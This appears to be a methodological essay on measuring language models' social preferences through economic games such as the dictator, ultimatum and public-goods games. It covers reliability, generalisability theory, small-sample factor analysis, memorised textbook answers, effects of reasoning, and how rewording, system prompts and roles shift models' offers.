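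Correcting a correlation for unreliable measurement makes the estimate larger without adding evidence that the relation exists, so the corrected figure can look more certain than it is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models described themselves in a questionnaire with how people rated samples of their writing. Self-described verbosity correlated with rated verbosity at 0.40. The questionnaire scores hardly changed between runs, but the ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so the correction divided 0.40 by about 0.56, the square root of 0.31, and raised it to 0.71. With only 25 models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the original correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 and 1.25, a range that still includes zero and extends past 1, the highest possible correlation.

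The corrected correlation also depends on which sources of error the reliability estimate includes. If a model gives nearly the same answer on every run, its scores have a run-to-run reliability close to 1 and the correction changes almost nothing, even if a small change in wording would produce different scores. The corrected correlation describes scores without measurement error, so a developer who must choose a model from one noisy score should use the uncorrected correlation.

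Noise can't explain every weak correlation either. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 psychological tests. Two tests of working memory correlated at 0.076 across the models, compared with 0.317 across people. The models' scores on these two tests had reliabilities of at least 0.972, so correcting for noise would leave the correlation below 0.08.

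### Splitting up the variation between models

The Spearman-Brown formula groups together all the variation that games don't share. Separating the sources of that variation is useful for language models because each source needs a different remedy.

| Source of variation | Example | How to average it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model gives more than another across games and wordings | This is the difference the profile should capture |
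| Model-by-game | A model is unusually generous in the trust game but not in the dictator game | Use more games |
| Model-by-prompt | A model gives unusually little when the prompt calls the other player an opponent | Use more wordings |
| Random sampling | The same model gives £5 on one run and £3 on the next | Use more runs |

Leaving wording aside for the moment, let σ²m be the variance between models' overall levels, σ²mg the model-by-game variance and σ²e the variance between runs. If every model plays *G* games *R* times each, the reliability of its average score, as a measure of how it compares with other models across games of this kind, is

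σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mg/*G* + σ²e/(*G*·*R*)).

The coefficient comes from generalisability theory, a branch of psychological measurement. With one run per game it reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula.

Suppose, for illustration, that the variance is 0.4 for the model, 0.5 for model-by-game and 0.1 for random sampling. Running one game 100 times gives a reliability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.001) = 0.44. Running eight games once each gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.0625 + 0.0125) = 0.84, with less than a tenth as many runs. Using all eight runs on one game would give only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.0125) = 0.44.

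| Games | Runs of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.84 |

The developer with one game might not notice the problem. If she ran the same game another 100 times, the two sets of averages would agree almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.9/0.901, or 0.999. But more than half of the stable differences between her models would be specific to that game, and repeating it would not make the result more general. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains the same effect in essay marking. Two raters who mark the same essay task usually agree well, partly because a student's particular success with that task counts as part of the student's ability.

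Adding games helps more than adding repetitions because it reduces both kinds of error, whereas adding repetitions reduces only the random kind. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) measured how models rank 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or doing repetitive work, using five question formats, which are comparable to the games in a battery. With five formats and five repetitions, the coefficient for a model's ranking was 0.348. Doubling the repetitions would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516 with the same number of answers. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

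These numbers are rough because Hung's paper came from a short research sprint and his main analysis covers only five models, as three others gave too many unusable answers. The numbers also depend on the formats being reasonably different from one another. Asking models to choose between two outcomes and asking them to predict that choice gave results that correlated at 0.99, so the second format added almost nothing. A battery with a £10 dictator game and a £20 dictator game would probably have the same weakness.

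Repetition matters more when answers vary more from run to run. If the invented run-to-run variance were 2 instead of 0.1, running eight games once each would give a coefficient of only 0.56, and running each ten times would raise it to 0.82. A small pilot can estimate the variances before researchers run the full battery. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, uses a similar coefficient to determine whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models.

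Wording should have its own term because a battery with a single wording cannot separate the effect of that wording from differences between models that hold across wordings. Suppose all eight games call the other player an opponent, and half of the apparent model variance of 0.4 comes from differences in how models react to that word. The developer would still calculate a coefficient of 0.84, but only 0.2 of the variance would remain after a change of wording, so the correct coefficient is 0.2/0.475, or 0.42. Giving each game a different wording would raise it to 0.67 without extra runs, if reactions to the wordings are independent.

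*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows the benefit of varying prompts outside social-preference games, in measuring how difficult each test question is for a model. With one prompt configuration, the measure's reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging over 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that answered better than chance. Averaging did not help with models that were only guessing, because they had no consistent differences in difficulty to measure.

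Running one prompt repeatedly differs from retesting a person after a month, because a model that keeps no memory between conversations has no changes of mood or circumstances to average out. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats repetition as a way to measure randomness in the answers, and says it may also reveal that the provider has updated the model without announcing it. The paper recommends rewording the test as a separate check.

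The coefficient also applies only to comparisons between models. If every model gives more in the trust game than in the dictator game, the choice of games doesn't affect which model ranks highest, but it does affect a claim that a model gives away 40% of its money. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative reliability from absolute reliability, which also counts differences between games that all models share as error. Absolute reliability is the right standard for a developer who wants a model to pass a fixed threshold.

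### When one score covers two traits

A high reliability doesn't prove that a battery measures one thing. Suppose a researcher averaged the scores from 20 cooperation games and 20 punishment games. Peysakhovich and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 within cooperation games, 0.23 within punishment games and almost zero between the two types. With those correlations, the average correlation between games would be only 0.16, but the formula would still give a reliability of 0.88.

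That score would be repeatable but hard to interpret. An agent that shares generously and never punishes could get the same middling score as one that shares little and punishes every unfair offer. Epstein himself warned that inappropriate averaging loses information and can reduce reliability and validity. Separate scores for sharing and punishing would distinguish these agents, and a factor analysis of enough agents could show that two scores are needed.

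### Few models, many relatives

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations, and correlations from a handful of models are very imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.4 across five models is compatible with a true value from about −0.75 to 0.95. The range is 0.01 to 0.69 with 25 models and 0.22 to 0.55 with 100, but running each model more times doesn't narrow it.

A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 subjects. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) cites this rule but notes that researchers dispute such thresholds. It found no stable factors in a sample of 88. Few studies of models include 100 subjects. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 80 models after screening out behaviours that were unstable, specific to certain tasks or much the same in every model.

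Repeated runs of the same model don't count as separate subjects towards the 100. Contreras asked every model every question 30 times and used half of the runs to look for factors. He gave each of those runs a weight of one fifteenth, so his sample remained 25 models. His questionnaire had 240 questions suitable for the analysis, nearly ten times the number of models, so he relied on checking whether the same factors reappeared when he changed the data.

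One of those checks was to leave out each developer's models in turn. Most of the factors hardly changed, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. Its similarity to the original factor was 0.611, on an index where 1 means that two factors have the same composition. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they tend to be similar. If 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and models from the same developer correlate at 0.8, they provide about as much information about the average model as six independent ones.

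Hou and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly drawing whole families of models at random and rerunning the factor analysis. Their 54 models belonged to 23 families. The second of their two factors was unstable, with a 95% interval from 0.421 to 0.995 on the same index. Treating the 54 models as independent could easily have made that factor look more stable.

However, family names are an imperfect guide to which models have similar profiles. In Hung's data, the profiles of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, from two different Chinese developers, correlated at 0.95. The profiles of Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3, which began as the same model and received different further training, correlated at 0.05. Hermes gave so many unusable answers that noise may explain the low figure, but the similarity of GLM and Kimi is harder to dismiss. Researchers should check which models behave alike as well as which share a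 developer.

Small samples affect the overall scores too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks and estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.251. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, too wide to tell whether the score is worthless or good. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports a similar problem in games. Multiplying the payoffs affected the average cooperation of five models, but the average effect was no longer statistically significant when Grok 4.20 was excluded. The other four models still responded, but in different ways.

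### Models that always give the same answer

Some models' choices show no variation for these formulas to analyse. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used matching pennies, in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. When the payoffs favoured one action and the model could reason before answering, Gemma 4 made the same choice all 40 times on 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. The model might still choose differently on occasion, because one that did so 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of making 40 identical choices.

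Identical answers may also be unrelated to the trait being measured. In one test by Hou and colleagues, models judged whether strings of letters followed a grammar and then placed a low or high bet on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, usually the low one, which might suggest extreme caution. The researchers then repeated the test on 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for, and only seven reliably followed the amount. Much of the apparent caution was a preference for a label, which repeating the original prompt could not have revealed.

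Varying the task is therefore a better test of a constant answer than repeating it. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites each of its games in 40 ways that change the story but not the choices or payoffs, so a model with stable preferences about payoffs should make the same choice in every version.

Other changes to the game should affect how much a model gives, and the size of the effect can identify the rule the model is following. Suppose a model gives £5 out of £10 in every ordinary dictator game. If the experimenter triples whatever the recipient gets, a model that always hands over half will still give £5, but one that equalises the two players' final amounts will give only £2.50, leaving each with £7.50. If the experimenter halves the gift instead, the equalising model should give about £6.67. These predictions can be tested on a single model, without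 a sample of other models for comparison.

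## What one game shows about a language model

The simplest way to measure a language model's social preferences is to give it one game many times and average the answers. Two papers from 2026 did this with the ultimatum game, testing sixteen models in total. Each model answered hundreds of times, so the averages are precise, but a generous average can have several explanations, most of which don't involve concern for the other player.

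### Offers from sixteen models

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play as dictators and as ultimatum proposers. They took the instructions from a 2011 experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in north-east India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about 1,600 hours of local wages). Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees. Each model played each game 300 times at each stake. In half of these runs, they told the model it already had 493 rupees.

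A proposer who fears rejection should give more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Only the first five models in the table did so. The figures are averages over the five stakes.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
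| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

It is unclear which models two of the rows describe, because the paper's list of technical identifiers gives GPT-5 for the model the paper calls GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one it calls Opus 4.1.

GPT-4 gave less than half as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the last five models failed to distinguish a game with a veto from one without, but a model that ignored the veto would give about the same in both. The instructions may explain the difference. Andersen and colleagues wanted low offers because half of their participants had to respond to them, so they argue at some length in the ultimatum prompt that a responder who wants money should accept anything and that the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator prompt contains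 only a shorter version of this advice. A model that follows advice more closely when it comes with a longer argument would also give less in the ultimatum game. Removing the advice from both prompts would test this explanation.

In the Indian experiment, average offers fell from 24% at the lowest stake to 12% at 20,000 rupees. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily, from 5.9% to almost nothing. This may not reflect any weighing of the stakes, because a model that always offered about the smallest possible amount would show the same pattern. An offer of one rupee is 5% of 20 rupees but only 0.5% of 200. Other models changed how much they gave in ways that are hard to connect with any motive. In the dictator game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in every run at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly 20% in every run at 2,000.

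In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in both roles of the ultimatum game. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the opponent was a human or another AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a human. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 68% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. The larger Llama 3.3 gave away practically everything when it played for itself against another AI. When it advised a human, it recommended offers about 72 percentage points lower, so the same model would look extremely generous in one test and stingy in another.

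When the stakes were higher, four models offered less, Google's Gemma offered more and GPT-5 mini did not change its offers. DeepSeek's model offered 27 points more to a human than to an AI, while Gemma offered 24 points less. A larger offer to a human could come from concern for people or from an expectation that people reject low offers. Dictator games with human and AI recipients would separate these explanations, but Araujo and Uhlig ran only the ultimatum game.

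Inequality aversion can't explain offers above half, since they cost the proposer money and leave the proposer with less than the other player. The models usually justified such offers as a way to avoid rejection. In one case, Mistral 7B recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to another AI. A proposer who cares only about money should prefer a certain $1 to offering an even split only if the even split has less than a 20% chance of being accepted. Yet when Mistral was the responder, the minimum share it would accept averaged 47%. If it expected others to respond as it did, it had little reason to offer more than half.

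### Recalling a textbook game

Economists have published experiments on the ultimatum game since 1982, so a model's training data probably includes the game's theory and typical results. A model could therefore offer 40% by recalling those results, just as it recalls the capital of France. Horton and colleagues raised this concern about memorisation when discussing simulated experiments.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues print two examples. In both, the model names the ultimatum game, recalls that people often reject offers below about 20% and that proposers commonly offer 30% to 40%, and then leans towards offering 5 rupees out of 20. This recall may explain what the model expects the responder to do, but it doesn't settle what the model is trying to achieve. An economist playing for money would use the same figures to predict the responder,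 and the model partly uses them that way.

Araujo and Uhlig conclude from their models' stated reasons that copying published results plays little or no part in the models' behaviour. But these reasons are weak evidence, because a model could reproduce a remembered answer and still justify it in terms of fairness. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which models' explanations omitted features of the prompt that had systematically affected their answers.

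A better test is to change the game so that the remembered answer no longer fits, for example by disguising it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote its public-goods game as a story for two models, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o1-mini. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, so the usual wording probably did not cause the difference between them. However, a model may recognise a familiar game inside a story.

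Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, because the best-known answer can then be wrong. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, used 121 versions of a two-player game that people had played at a festival in Barcelona. In every version, each player got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator ranged from 5 to 15, and the payoff for cooperating with a defector ranged from 0 to 10. Some versions are prisoner's dilemmas, but in others a selfish player does best by cooperating. A small Qwen model from Alibaba closely followed the self-interested prediction across the whole range, so it wasn't simply repeating the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma.

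Few comparisons between models and people test predictions for new scenarios. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one did. Both of the ultimatum studies changed the amount to be split, but the textbook answer is a percentage, so it stayed the same. The dictator game with a tripled gift would be more informative.

### Suspected tests and imaginary money

In one of its two printed answers, DeepSeek-R1 also considers whether the experiment is testing if participants follow the rational advice, and it repeatedly tries to work out which answer the user wants. If a model treats the game as a possible test, it might act generously because a good assistant would. Levitt and List raise a similar concern about scrutiny in human experiments.

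Common prompts reveal that the game is a test. Polachek and colleagues welcome the model to a "study of decision-making". Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tell every model at the start that it is in a study. Because this information is the same in every condition, the results can't show how much it affects the model's choices. To find out, a researcher would have to present the same choice, with the same consequences, both as an experiment and as part of an ordinary task. A preference about payoffs should produce the same division in both. Neither of these studies made that comparison, nor did Araujo and Uhlig.

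The prompts in the stakes study also promise payment in cash and in private, which a language model can't receive. The model loses no more money by keeping nothing out of 200,000 rupees than by keeping nothing out of 20, so it is responding to a number in the text rather than to real stakes.

The 493 rupees of initial wealth are equally imaginary, but nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt mentioned them. The offers of GPT-4 and Kimi fell by about 15 percentage points. In the Indian experiment, wealth had no significant effect. Inequality aversion would predict higher offers, because a richer proposer has more reason to share with someone who may have nothing.

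An experimenter could give an agent something it needs for its task, such as a limited number of web searches, and let it share them with another agent. If the agent gives away half of every imaginary sum but keeps all its searches, its gifts in the ordinary game are weak evidence of what it will sacrifice. Sharing searches would make the agent's own task harder, so the result would show how it weighs that task against another agent's. A developer would probably find that more useful than a measure of generosity. Neither of the ultimatum studies required the agent to give up anything it needed for a task.

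### Misreading the rules

A model may also choose generously because it has misunderstood the payoffs. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to reply with only the label of its choice, it cooperated almost at random, as if it had no consistent tendencies. They then made it reason through the payoffs first, and used the Qwen model to discard answers with logical errors. The remaining answers closely resembled those of people: the model cooperated 40% of the time on average, and people 48%.

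The filtered result includes only the answers that another model judged to be logical, so it may not show how Llama would act as an agent whose decisions nobody filters.

Some versions of the game can reveal mistakes without a filter. Suppose a player who cooperates gets 10 if the other player cooperates and 8 if the other defects, while a player who defects gets 6 if the other cooperates and 5 if the other defects. Cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. It also never leaves the cooperator behind, since a defector gets only 6 when the cooperator gets 8. Selfish, generous and envious players should therefore all cooperate, and a model that often defects is probably confused. Including a few such games would show how far to trust a model's choices in the others.

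Confusion might also explain some of the extreme offers Araujo and Uhlig report. Their prompt says there is $10 "to distribute" between two players, and the answer has one space for the amount to keep and another for the amount to distribute. A model that copies the $10 into the second space will appear to have given everything away. This can't be the whole explanation, because the advice prompts use the same word and Llama 3.3 recommended much lower offers there. A researcher could easily check for confusion by asking the model how much each player will end up with.

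### Reasoning to a fixed depth

A model's choice may also reflect how many steps ahead it reasons. Economists study this with the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who doesn't think about the others might pick 50. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 50 should choose 33, and someone who expects 33 should choose 22. These are called level-0, level-1 and level-2 players. Perfectly rational players who knew that everyone else was equally rational would all choose 0.

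In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes this contest and a ten-round public-goods game. He argues that each model retrieves a level of reasoning from its training according to the type of game, then uses that level throughout. In the beauty contest, larger models generally guessed lower, but only after he set aside two of the six sizes. The remaining four had a one in 24 chance of falling in that order at random. The largest model always guessed about 44.4, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100. That is two steps of reasoning if a player starts from 100, but less than one if the player starts from 50.

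The public-goods results are more informative. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, out of an endowment of 20. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known number of rounds. This looks strategic, because cooperation can increase a player's later earnings if the game may continue. But the model usually didn't contribute less in the final round, even when the prompt identified it, although a strategic player should, because no later earnings are possible.

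An unconditional altruist would have no reason to contribute less in the last round, but it also wouldn't care whether the game had a fixed end. Teo's explanation fits both results, since the model may associate open-ended games with cooperation without working out what follows from the current round. He notes that other researchers have found last-round defection in more capable models, so the explanation may apply only to smaller ones.

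The idea of levels fits public-goods games less well than beauty contests. One step of reasoning is enough to see that a selfish player should contribute nothing, and further steps don't change that answer. Teo treats the slope of a model's contribution schedule as a measure of reasoning depth, and finds that it rises with model size to between 0.47 and 0.70, close to the human range. Fischbacher and colleagues used the same kind of schedule to identify conditional cooperators. We can't tell from the slope alone whether it reflects reasoning depth or conditional cooperation. Repeating the control with computer partners would help, since a slope that stayed the same there would not reflect concern for others.

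### When reasoning changes the choice

In 2025, two papers reported that language models become less cooperative when they reason more. Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in a one-shot public-goods game in which players could contribute either everything or nothing. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33% of trials when it first had to write 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation sharply.

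The paper compares this with a finding by Rand and colleagues that people who decide faster contribute more, though researchers still dispute what that result means. The change in GPT-4o may have a simpler explanation. In an example with five reasoning steps, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The rules of the game didn't tell the model to pursue its own interest, so writing out the steps may have introduced a new goal as well as more careful thought.

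Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. Each cell gives the result without extended reasoning, then the result with it.

| Pair | Average dictator gift | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public-goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
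| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Every change is in the same direction, but the sizes differ greatly. OpenAI released its two models several months apart, so they may differ in much more than reasoning. The Claude pair is a cleaner comparison because it is one model with a setting switched off and on, and its cooperation hardly changed in two of the three games.

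The option labels may also affect the model's choices. Cooperation was always Option A in these prompts, and so was punishment in two further games. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials across the four games. This could reflect a strong tendency to cooperate and to punish those who don't, or a preference for the first option, like the label preference Hou and colleagues found in models' bets. Swapping the labels would distinguish between these explanations.

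Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of one model play a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round, the agents chose between a group in which members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group in which they could not. They then contributed up to 20 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, compared with 5.4 for the reasoning model o1-mini. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed more as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high figure comes from a single run, so the increase is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation.

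Both papers mostly concern games in which a selfish player does best by giving nothing, so their results can't distinguish a model that has become selfish from one that has started to calculate payoffs. Cera Palatsi and colleagues varied the payoffs, which helps separate the two. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step, it cooperated less in games where defecting against a cooperator paid more than mutual cooperation, and more in games where cooperating with a defector paid at least as much as defecting against a cooperator. Reasoning seems to have made this small model more responsive to the payoffs.

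Results for later models are also mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, gave away 22% as a dictator in the stakes study, even though the prompt said that giving the minimum would earn the most. That study didn't test the same model with reasoning switched off, and its latest answers date from January 2026. For DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, the result depended heavily on the prompt. It gave almost nothing in the stakes study but 28% in Li and Shirado's version, which didn't include that statement.

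If a model chooses differently when it reasons, neither choice is necessarily its true preference. The choice it makes without reasoning may be a habit from training, and the one it makes with reasoning may come from game theory it has learned. The relevant reasoning setting for a profile is the one the agent will use in its work. The other players matter too. In repeated games, Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated less and less when it played with o1, while o1 cooperated more. Groups with two of each ended with less than 50% cooperation.

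### Simulating people and measuring models

Many of these experiments test whether models can replace human participants in research, so a model succeeds if its answers match what people do. Profiling a model means describing its own dispositions, whether or not they resemble a person's. A model can predict human generosity accurately without tending to be generous when it acts as an agent.

The wording of the prompt affects whether a model's answers reflect its own behaviour or its predictions about people. Every prompt in the stakes study told the model to respond as if it were human, so the answers are partly predictions about people. Polachek and colleagues also ran a version of the ultimatum game that repeated this instruction at the end. This raised Kimi's offers by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4's by 15, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Someone who wants to know how an agent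 will bargain for a client should leave the instruction out.

A model can also match a human average without reaching it the way people do. In the Barcelona experiment, the researchers sorted people into several types, including those who always cooperated and those who cared mainly about doing better than their opponent. Llama's cooperation rates resembled the average across these types, but that doesn't mean the model is any one of them. Teo found a similar limit in the public-goods game, where none of his 360 combinations of settings reproduced the human distribution. Making the model's answers more random only spread them around one typical choice.

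In the game with rewards and punishments, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens, close to the human average of 18.3 in the experiment on which the game was based. But people punished about 1.7 times for every reward they gave, while Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards. From contributions alone, the model would seem to cooperate as people do, although it hardly uses the punishments that people relied on.

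A good match in one experiment is also weak evidence of a match in the next. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of models with people across 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

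## How prompts and personas change the result

A model can't play a game without a prompt, so every score describes a model together with its prompt. Suppose a company gives its customer-service agent the dictator game, and the agent gives away 40% of the money. That figure may describe the model's weights, the numbers set in training that stay the same in every use. If so, the model should also give about 40% under other companies' system prompts. The figure may instead describe the model only under this system prompt, which is enough if the company never uses another. If the prompt tells the model to be Sam, a warm and generous adviser, the 40% may describe Sam, and a different model playing Sam might give about the same.

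Prompts often change the results of games considerably. A model that gives half under one prompt and nothing under another may have no disposition to share, or its disposition may be the way its giving varies with conditions. Someone who is generous to friends and cool towards strangers may still have a stable character, much as Mischel argued about people who are aggressive only towards those they have power over.

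Neutral rewording of a prompt helps to test whether a model has a disposition at all. It gives neither a person nor a model a reason to act differently, so small shifts in behaviour support a disposition and large ones count against it, even if we define a disposition as a pattern of behaviour. Telling the dictator in a dictator game that the recipient is a friend is different, because it may reasonably change the gift a lot. If the model has a stable disposition, that change should reappear in new wordings, whereas a model without one might respond to "friend" in one prompt and ignore it in the next. Instructing a model to be selfish doesn't help to show whether it has a disposition, since models with and without a firm one could both obey.

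### Rewording without changing the meaning

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game by hand. They ran each version ten times on eight models, usually with $10 to divide and a one-line system prompt. Most models typically chose an even split. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely departed from it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its division sharply in response to small changes in wording. It was far more generous when the prompt gave the sum in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", although both name the same currency. Grok 3 mini was also erratic, as was Mixtral to some extent.

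The size of the wording effect is hard to judge from these results. Einwiller and colleagues' plots pool the ten wordings with the ten repetitions, so random sampling may account for part of the spread. Each model also extracted the amounts from its own free-form answers, and a weak model may have made mistakes.

The size of a shift matters mainly relative to the differences between models. If one model gives between 46% and 52% across ten wordings and another gives between 25% and 33%, we can safely call the first more generous in this game. If the second gives anything from 10% to 60%, which model looks more generous depends on the wording.

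*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* tests a broader kind of rewording, with 40 stories for each game. For each model, the study uses some of the stories to fit a formula that predicts choices from the payoffs. It then applies that formula to a story it had left out and compares it with a formula fitted to that story itself. The difference runs from 0, where the two formulas work identically, to 1. It averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.46 for public-goods games, 0.48 for ultimatum games and 0.53 for both dictator and trust games.

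These figures show that stories affect social games much more than gambles, but they don't show that gifts change by half. The scale records how often the two formulas' predictions differ, not by how much. Two formulas that predict gifts of £4 and £5 could score as badly as two that predict £0 and £5. Another calculation in the paper suggests more modest shifts, since adding the story to a formula based on payoffs explained only 3 to 8 more percentage points of the variation in choices. That average includes lotteries and other games where the story matters less, so the effect on social games may be larger.

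Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average difference from 0.37 to 0.33, but increased it in the ultimatum game. Perhaps reasoning let the models elaborate on whatever idea of fairness the story suggested. DeepSeek-R1 was fairly consistent across stories in lotteries, beauty contests and games with an explicit payoff table, but the researchers did not test it on the four social games.

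The paper argues that an agent aligned with its user's wishes should respond only to the payoffs, which assumes that the user considers the story irrelevant. That assumption probably holds when "Player A" becomes "Employee 47", but List's experiment with earned money suggests it may not hold when a windfall becomes a wage. Before counting a shift as evidence against a trait, a researcher therefore has to argue that the rewording was neutral.

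Studies of consumer choice suggest that rewording a prompt may change exact values more than rankings. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) had GPT-4o act as a shopper and showed it claims of varying strength about a product's popularity. Stronger claims had more influence under all four wordings of the task, but the estimated effect of a "strong" claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%. Models also differ in how much wording affects them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for hotel features and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's values were fairly stable across rewordings. GPT-4o's varied more, and some of Llama 3.3 70B's became negative.

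### Changing the system prompt or the role

Einwiller and colleagues also compared eight system prompts, including an empty one and the longer prompts used in commercial chatbots. Short prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference to most models. The prompts written for DeepSeek's chatbot and for Grok each made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt written for Claude had no marked effect. The paper is inconsistent about two models. It lists Llama among those that the longer prompts made more generous, then says that Llama did not change significantly across system prompts. It also reports a marked shift for DeepSeek's model, but later describes that model as stable in every setting.

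A company that tests a model with an empty system prompt can't assume the score will hold once it adds several paragraphs of instructions. Those instructions can change the score without mentioning money or generosity, so it's hard to predict which prompts will matter.

The role the prompt assigns can matter even more. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), had models advise a dictator called Player A, play Player A themselves, or divide the money with the user. The table gives approximate offers for seven of the ten models, based on the paper's regression estimates.

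| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |

Four of these models recommended giving almost nothing when they advised Player A. Llama 3.3's offers in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games also fell when it advised a human. Asking for advice changes the question, because an adviser has a duty to the person it advises. A model that gives away its own imaginary money but protects a client's may be following a sensible rule. The score from the advice prompt is more relevant for an agent that will negotiate on someone's behalf.

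The difference between the last two columns is harder to explain. The model makes the decision for itself in both, yet Mistral Small 3.1 gave 44% to an abstract Player B and only 16% to the user. A wish to please the user would have had the opposite effect. OLMo 2 gave about half in every role, so we can describe its behaviour in this game without specifying the role.

Most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested favoured offers near an even split in at least one role, although Gemma 3 always gave nothing. This looks like inequality aversion, but some of it may come from confusing the dictator game with the ultimatum game. In the paper's version of the dictator game, the recipient can refuse an offer, but the dictator then keeps everything, so refusal can't hurt the dictator. Yet Phi 4's justification for offering 40% was partly that people commonly accept such offers.

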